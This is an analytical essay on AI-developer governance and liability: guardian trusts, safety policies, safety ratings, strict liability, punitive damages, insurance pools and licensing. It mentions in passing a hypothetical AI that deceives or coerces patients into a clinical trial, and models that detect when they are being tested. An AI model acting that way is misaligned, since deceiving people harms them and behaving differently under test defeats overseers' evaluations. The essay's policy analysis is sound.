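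Customers boycotted Unilever, several American states sold their holdings of its shares, and Unilever and the directors went to court. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors had brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Unilever separated off its ice-cream businesses in 2025, so the directors can no longer impose costs on it.

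Gioino puts the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion, with the share price down 8% in the first week. Much of the fall probably had other causes. Unilever warned in the same week that rising costs would hurt its profits, and in January 2022 investors reacted badly to its attempt to buy a large consumer health business from GSK. The states sold less than $1 billion of shares, a small sum for a company of Unilever's size. There is much better evidence that the directors defeated their own purpose than that they cost Unilever $20 billion.

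Fried and Reiter's other example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. They argue that it nearly wiped out investors and may have made the company less safe, because Altman returned, the directors who opposed him left, and several researchers later started competing companies. This is plausible but hard to test, because the board's main reason may not have been safety and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the board had kept him.

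Both boards had a legal right to decide but depended on people who could bypass them. Unilever owned the ice-cream business, and OpenAI's staff could leave. Outsiders can learn from this that a guardian's formal powers achieve little unless the people who do the work will accept its decisions. That does not mean investors should be able to dismiss guardians, who would then be less likely to provoke a disastrous fight but also less likely to insist on a precaution worth $46 billion to the public.

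Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, so there is very little evidence. Self-governing foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, which offer a looser comparison. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-controlled companies replace managers less often, finance themselves more conservatively and survive longer than others. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In late 2025 it forced out most of the board after the company lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs.

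OpenAI's foundation is more like Novo Nordisk's than like the directors of Ben & Jerry's, because it has a lot of money at stake. With 26% of the shares, it would bear about $3.6 billion of the $14 billion cost of the six-month delay. That should discourage it from ordering pointless delays, but it also gives it a reason to avoid useful ones, since the lost money would have gone to charity. The Danish record suggests that foundations with large stakes can run durable businesses, but it doesn't show that they would protect people outside the business at the business's expense.

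Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the foundation's stake is an advantage because the more the company succeeds, the more money the foundation will have for its mission. This answers the complaint that the restructuring took wealth from the charity, but it leaves open what the foundation will do when success and safety conflict.

Anthropic argues that safety and commercial success conflict less than critics suppose. According to Morley and his co-authors, its founders believe that a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The lawyers call the trust a "modest experiment" and defend its flexibility because nobody has tried anything like it before. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its structure could lead to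 decisions against their "short, medium or long-term" financial interests. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later, but it does not commit the company to any such decision.

### What the companies did when caution was expensive

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever it could not meet its own safety standards for them. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with a policy of delaying development if it both led the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

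That can be a good argument from outsiders' point of view. In the earlier example, a rival with an equally dangerous model cut the harm prevented by a six-month delay from $52 billion to $13 billion, which was less than the delay cost. But Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions are met, and a company that wants to continue can usually find a rival close behind. Anthropic also had more money at stake than in 2023, having announced $30 billion of new investment at a valuation of $380 billion less than two weeks before the change.

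The trust did not prevent the revision. Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the trust about changes, and the trust's right to elect a majority of directors had fully phased in by November 2024, according to AI Lab Watch. The trustees may have been too weak to object or may have found the argument convincing.

Developers with other kinds of owner have made similar exceptions. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's adoption of some measures depends on what the rest of the industry does. A trust, a nonprofit and two founders with extra votes all oversaw a similar retreat from promises to act regardless of what rivals did, which suggests that competition mattered more than the charters.

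In an essay on September 12, 2026, Amodei urged all AI developers to slow down together. According to Moran, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes "seriously wrong". Anthropic released a new model days later, which was consistent with his call for a joint slowdown but shows that the company was not willing to slow down first. Anthropic also told investors that its plans depended on using AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this, according to thezvi. He concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if others did.

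Hindustan Times reported that Amodei promised on listing day to take as long as safety required. His promise went further because he attached no condition about competitors. The two positions agree as long as Anthropic believes its next model is safe enough. They would conflict if it had serious doubts and a rival was about to overtake it, and the February revision suggests that Anthropic would then proceed rather than wait.

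The share of computing power a company devotes to safety is another test of its caution. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never received the promised amount. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show which company was more careful. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI throughout, but it did not make the company keep its promise.

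In September, Altman linked OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 to safety. But according to The Decoder, he had also been unwilling to go public for less than $1 trillion. OpenAI passed that valuation in its private funding round in November, so the threshold alone can't explain why it is still waiting. However, it had to abandon its hope of $1.4 trillion in that round, which suggests that the price still mattered. Postponing a listing also requires little sacrifice when private investors will provide $11 billion instead. It spares the company some pressure from public shareholders, but it doesn't slow the development of models.

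Anthropic accepted a more obvious loss in its dispute with the Pentagon. It sought assurances that the government would not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic put a principle ahead of an important customer, but losing one customer, even the US government, is much less damaging than falling behind in the AI race. The founders have not yet had to choose whether to fall behind with no prospect of other developers joining them.

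At Meta, outside shareholders were more cautious than Mark Zuckerberg. The company spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Straits Times. Zuckerberg's votes had let him ignore those shareholders.

### Safety ratings of developers with different owners

Two nonprofits have published ratings of most of the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The French group SaferAI scores how well companies' published policies manage risk.

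| Developer | Who controlled it | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders and other directors, some chosen by the trust | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's founders | C | 20% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | D | 22% |
| xAI | Musk | D | 18% |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | D | Not in this comparison |

The two developers with mission guardians came first in both ratings, though neither did well. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of extremely capable AI, the part of the index closest to the danger that owners have least reason to prevent.

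If the grades were random, the two companies with guardians would take the top two of the six places one time in 15. The two companies also have much in common besides guardians. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies were started by people who were unusually worried about AI. Such people are more likely both to set up a guardian and to publish safety tests, so the guardian may not be the cause of the higher grade.

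The ratings also partly measure the charters themselves. The Future of Life Institute's graders consider a company's legal structure and mission when they assess its governance, so a developer can gain marks for having a trust even if the trust never changes a decision. Both organisations also rely heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that publishes good policies and ignores them may score higher than one that is careful but publishes less.

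Comparing a developer before and after a change of ownership would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's grade rose from C in July 2025 to C+ in December, shortly after its restructuring. But Google DeepMind's grade also rose one step, from C− to C, without a change of ownership.

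## Liability and insurance that would make owners bear outsiders' losses

A trust or foundation protects outsiders only if the people who run it choose to. Liability makes harm expensive even for owners who care only about money, but a developer may do more harm than it can pay for. Several proposals would therefore also draw on money from the company's insurers, its rivals, its shareholders' other wealth and, finally, taxpayers.

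### Strict liability and the law in December 2026

Someone who sues an AI developer under ordinary American negligence law has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Not building the system doesn't count as one, according to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024). Such a case is hard to win if even the developer can't explain why its model misbehaved.

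Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was negligent. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor, compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities already subject to strict liability. Courts could apply the same rule to advanced AI, or legislatures could require them to. Victims would still have to prove that a particular developer's model had caused the harm.

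A strictly liable developer also pays for harm that reasonable precautions don't prevent, so it has a reason to consider not releasing a model at all. But Shavell showed that a negligence rule can make a judgment-proof company, one that can't pay for all the harm it causes, more careful than strict liability would if courts know how much care is enough. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest where courts don't know how much is enough, which is probably true for advanced AI today. Under either rule, shareholders lose at most the value of their shares, and victims' lawyers start investigating only after the harm.

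As of December 2026, Congress has not made AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That wording seems to cover a model that breaks into another company's computers unprompted, but it fits less well when a terrorist uses a model that is working as designed.

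California's law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026. It lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation of its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, a trivial sum for a company worth more than $1 trillion. The law doesn't change what developers owe the people they injure.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings. Unlike damages, a court order to stop would work even against a company that could never pay for the harm. But a judge would have to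 halt much of an industry because of a disaster that hasn't happened, under laws written mainly for ordinary commercial misconduct.

### Damages for near misses

Courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or kills everyone. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed collecting them earlier, when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked a catastrophe.

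Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their illness. Weil would add punitive damages because the developer had released a system that would deceive people and that might have done something far worse.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives his formula for the punitive damages, S, that one victim would receive:

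S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the average harm, estimated at the time of release, from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total loss that the developer should have expected to cause in cases where it could pay. E_P measures how much precautions against the victim's kind of injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

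Suppose, as Weil does, that releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $13 million, N is $104 billion. Suppose also that the system does $50 million of harm to deceived patients and another $50 million to customers who lose data through an ordinary software fault.

| | Deceived patients | Customers who lost data |
|---|---|---|
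| Total loss | $50m | $50m |
| Link to the catastrophe (E_P) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Link relative to the average of 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Punitive damages for each $1m of loss | $1.73bn | $0.35bn |
| Total punitive damages | $87bn | $17bn |

The developer pays $104 billion in all, the average cost of the risk it had imposed on everyone. Fixing only the software fault would have saved it $50 million in ordinary damages but nothing in punitive damages, because the patients would have received the whole $104 billion. It could reduce that sum only by making extinction less likely or by preventing every injury that could lead to a lawsuit.

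The example assumes that these injuries were certain. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, C_T would be a tenth as large, and the punitive damages would be $1.04 trillion. At one in a hundred, the damages would be $10.4 trillion, and a developer worth $1.5 trillion would be judgment-proof again. Weil accepted, in replies to readers of his summary, that the scheme wouldn't work well if developers expected such warnings to be rare. He also saw a danger that developers would learn to prevent the warnings without doing much about the catastrophe.

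Juries would have to estimate N with the help of experts who had tested the model. If they took the chance of extinction to be one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, damages would rise tenfold. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout predicted that courts' estimates would vary widely and that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety. Weil replies, in an article republished by the Institute for Law & AI, that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk. This is true, but a jury would make its estimate only once, with $100 billion at stake, and could not correct it the next year as a regulator could.

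Existing law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this, but an ordinary statute can't override the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages ten or more times the victim's actual loss. In the example, they are 1,040 times the loss.

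### How an insurer could become a monitor

Compulsory insurance would make an insurer's money, as well as the developer's, available to cover outsiders' losses. Under Trout's 2024 proposal, developers would be strictly liable for a defined class of catastrophes, up to a cap, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. Developers would have to buy insurance, so their owners would pay for the risk every year through premiums, instead of only after a disaster that they might not expect.

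An insurer that might have to pay out $2 billion has good reason to investigate before it issues a policy. It can ask for test results, send its own engineers, charge more for weak security and refuse to renew the policy. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers American reactors, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and bases its prices partly on what they find. Trout reports from conversations with people in the industry that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate amount of insurers' attention.

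The price of insurance alone would have little effect on an AI developer. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cost $20 billion and cut the chance of a $13 trillion attack from 0.5% to 0.1%. Trout thinks the market could provide at most about $20 billion of cover for one company. An insurer that had promised to pay up to that amount would save only $80 million on average from the delay. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, no developer would accept a $20 billion delay for an $80 million discount.

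The insurer would have more influence if it could refuse cover, because a developer required to have insurance could not release its model without it. But the insurer would use this power to protect its own $20 billion, so it would care no more about an attack that did $13 trillion of harm than about one that did $20 billion.

Trout warns against requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of insurance each while letting insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would meet such a requirement through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to challenge it. He would instead require only the few most advanced developers to insure against named catastrophes, for at least $2 billion each, and would bar them from using captives.

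### What insurers cover now

OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. At $13 million per death, that would cover about 23 deaths. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money for lawsuits instead. Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement.

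Most insurance that might pay for damage done by AI comes from general policies that don't mention AI. Insurers have begun to exclude it. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), American insurers have been able to use a standard clause since January 2026 that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers have written their own. Policies written specifically for AI cover up to $50 million. Existing policies also almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so most would not cover several of the disasters that people most fear from AI.

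CBS News reported that Anthropic warned investors it might not find enough insurance. Insurers' reluctance is understandable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses occur at random and that insurers can assess their likelihood and size. A terrorist attack isn't random, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base estimates on. Many customers also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers entering a new market usually sell small policies and learn from the claims, but they can't learn that way from a disaster that would bankrupt them.

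Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that a developer might get a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit per year, but that insurers probably wouldn't supply much more than $500 million. Anthropic could easily afford a $2 billion policy, which would cost $200 million a year at 10%, so the constraint is a shortage of willing insurers.

Insurers have done better with dangers they anticipated. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. A specialist AI insurer might therefore be able to price particular disasters it had studied, but this record gives no reason to expect that it could price one nobody has imagined.

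### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

American reactor operators must carry insurance against harm to the public. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Operators buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. According to the Commission, this cost about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor in 2025, or roughly 0.2% of the limit. At the prices Trout heard, AI developers would pay about 30 to 45 times that rate.

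If an accident does more than $500 million of harm, the operators of all 95 covered reactors share the rest. They pay only after an accident, up to $158 million per reactor plus a surcharge of up to 5%. If an accident did $10 billion of harm, insurers would pay the first $500 million and the operators would pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), an operator must pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in one year, so victims might wait more than four years for all their money.

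Under the Price-Anderson Act, US nuclear operators' combined liability is capped at a little over $16 billion. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer of cover, but the act only commits Congress to consider further relief and specifies no source of funding. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Most of the cost of an accident that expensive in the United States would therefore fall on taxpayers or go unpaid.

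Sharing the cost of an accident gives every operator a reason to worry about the worst-run plant. After Three Mile Island, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. In one case that Trout describes, a utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. Cost-sharing was only part of the reason for this vigilance. Operators also feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them, and the regulator could close their plants.

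### Making AI developers insure one another

Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The members would contribute expertise that outside insurers lack, pay for shared safety research and have a reason to expose a careless member. Trout would encourage developers to form one by threatening to make the insurance industry provide cover at a higher price if they refused.

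Trout and some co-authors work for a company that sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the market they recommend. Their main nuclear example, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, mostly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, so the Price-Anderson pool is the better precedent for covering harm to outsiders.

Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed something closer to that pool. If one developer couldn't pay all its damages, the others would cover the excess, each paying a share based on how risky it is. According to University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025), a formula could estimate riskiness from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion did $3 trillion of harm, a rival with a fifth of the other members' combined riskiness would owe $300 billion of the $1.5 trillion excess.

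The developer that caused the disaster would lose no more than before, so it would behave better only if its rivals pressed it to. Those rivals would need to see its test results, which are trade secrets, and an agreement to restrain a competitor might break competition law. A careful developer might also take less care if it expected a reckless rival to ruin it anyway. Charging by computing power encourages developers to train smaller models but not to test them better.

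Reactor operators can spread a loss over 95 reactors, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI. Weil estimated that making several parties jointly liable would raise the largest payable loss by less than a factor of ten. That could cover many disasters that would bankrupt one company, provided the companies kept their value afterwards. If the disaster destroyed confidence in AI, they would all lose value just when they had to pay.

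Insurers can also raise money from investors by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The money sits in a trust from the start, so the buyers can't fail to pay. Trout and colleagues note that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover against cyberattacks, because setting aside the full amount is expensive.

### Shareholders who could lose more than their shares

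Hansmann and Kraakman proposed a more radical rule in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). If a company couldn't pay the people it had injured, its shareholders would have to pay the rest from their own money, in proportion to their shares. Lenders and suppliers would get no such right, because they can bargain for protection.

If a developer worth $1.5 trillion did $13 trillion of harm, its shareholders would lose their shares and owe another $11.5 trillion. Someone with $10,000 of shares would owe about $77,000, and a company with a 14.7% stake, like Amazon's in Anthropic, would owe about $1.7 trillion.

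If courts could collect everything, shareholders would gain $52 billion on average from the six-month delay, so they would be willing to pay $20 billion for it. They would still want the delay if courts could collect only about 30% of the $11.5 trillion. Receivers collected about half of what bank shareholders owed under the old double liability rule, though the sums were far smaller.

Critics have long objected that unlimited liability would make shares hard to trade. If victims could recover the whole debt from any one shareholder, a rich investor would have to check that the others could pay their part. Hansmann and Kraakman's proportional rule avoids this, because no shareholder has to cover another's part of the debt. California had a similar rule until 1931, and the economist Mark Weinstein found no sign that share prices changed when the state abolished it. This suggests that such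 shares can trade normally, though it could also mean that investors never expected to pay.

Shareholders might also sell when they saw a disaster coming. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned the shares when managers first realised that large claims were very likely, or when victims sued if that came first. This would stop shareholders from avoiding liability by selling at the last minute, but courts would have to establish what the managers knew and when.

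Collecting from shareholders is the more serious problem. In 1992 the legal scholar Joseph Grundfest argued that shares in dangerous companies would pass to investors whom courts couldn't reach, while rich Americans used other financial contracts to share in the profits. Janet Cooper Alexander pointed out that a state court might have no power over shareholders who lived elsewhere. Federal law could deal with shareholders in other states, but not easily with foreign ones. Evasion would be harder at a company worth trillions, because few investors outside the courts' reach have that much money, though some governments' investment funds do.

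Even shareholders who could pay the damages might be unable to make the company safer. Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders, and SpaceX's can't dismiss Musk. Unlimited liability would still push down the price of shares in a reckless company, and investors might refuse to buy shares without a real vote. But until that happened, savers could owe several times their investment because of decisions they couldn't stop.

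### The government as insurer of last resort

Trout and colleagues think disasters that cost more than about $50 billion are almost impossible to insure privately. A government can pay much more, and voters would probably expect it to help the victims even if it had never promised to. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout argued that the government should therefore charge developers before any disaster happens, through a fee for each large training run based on the likely harm. The money could support safety research.

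If the government set the fee equal to the average harm, the developer in the six-month example would owe $65 billion if it released the model at once and $13 billion if it waited. Waiting would cost the developer $20 billion but reduce its fee by $52 billion. The government would mainly have to monitor the risk rather than the company's finances, and it would collect the fee while the company could still pay.

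Setting the fee would be difficult, because developers know the most about their models and have a reason to understate the danger. Trout proposes surveying experts, including developers, and asking them to predict one another's answers. Experts would earn more if their answers proved more common than the group had predicted, which under certain conditions makes honesty the best strategy. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. This could reduce lying, but honest experts could still misjudge the danger.

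If the fee is too low, taxpayers subsidise the risk. The government used to charge reactor operators a fee based only on a plant's maximum power, which gave them no reward for running it safely. The liability cap is also a subsidy. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million a year per reactor in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008. The difference comes largely from assumptions about accidents too rare to measure, and estimates for AI would be even less certain. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that federal support for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy, has made policyholders less careful.

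Supporters reply that taxpayers already bear this risk for nothing, so even a low fee would be an improvement. This argument is reasonable if the government would rescue the victims anyway. But a formal guarantee could increase the total risk if it persuaded investors to finance models they would otherwise consider too dangerous.

### Why many authors want rules that apply before harm

Compensation after a disaster requires someone with enough money to pay and a working court to enforce payment. Even a government can run out of money, and no compensation is possible if everyone dies. For the largest losses, only measures that take effect before a disaster can change what a developer does.

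Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that regulation has the advantage when companies can't pay for the harm they might do or are likely to escape being sued, and that liability has it when companies understand the risks better than regulators do. AI developers fit both descriptions, since they could do more harm than they could pay for and know more about their models than regulators do.

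Under a licensing system, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before it trained or released a model. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require such approval before release, according to Transformer. Outside testing is a milder measure, in which independent specialists look for dangerous abilities and report what they find. Neither measure depends on the size of the developer's assets. But a test protects people only if somebody can act on a bad result, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

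Critics object that rules fall behind the technology. Lawfare gives the example of a rule requiring safety audits only for models above a certain size, which would miss dangerous abilities that later appeared in smaller ones. Approval also delays benefits. If a new model would bring the public $150 billion of benefits a year, a six-month wait would cost $75 billion, more than the $52 billion of average harm it prevented in the example. Licensing may also protect the large developers it is supposed to restrain, because they can afford lawyers and audits more easily than new competitors can.

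Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. His argument is strong for harms that developers can pay for, because they can then choose the cheapest precautions themselves. For larger harms, it depends on punitive damages, which US courts have never awarded on the basis he proposes.

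Trout doesn't regard insurance as a substitute for regulation either, but he acknowledges that it could become one by accident. If private insurers inspected developers well, governments might never hire the specialists they would need to do it themselves. Insurers could also help regulators by trying out safety standards that later become law. Property insurers did this with electrical equipment. They helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test it for fire hazards, and building codes later adopted many of the laboratory's standards. But those standards developed over decades, and people could learn from electrical fires because they were common and survivable.
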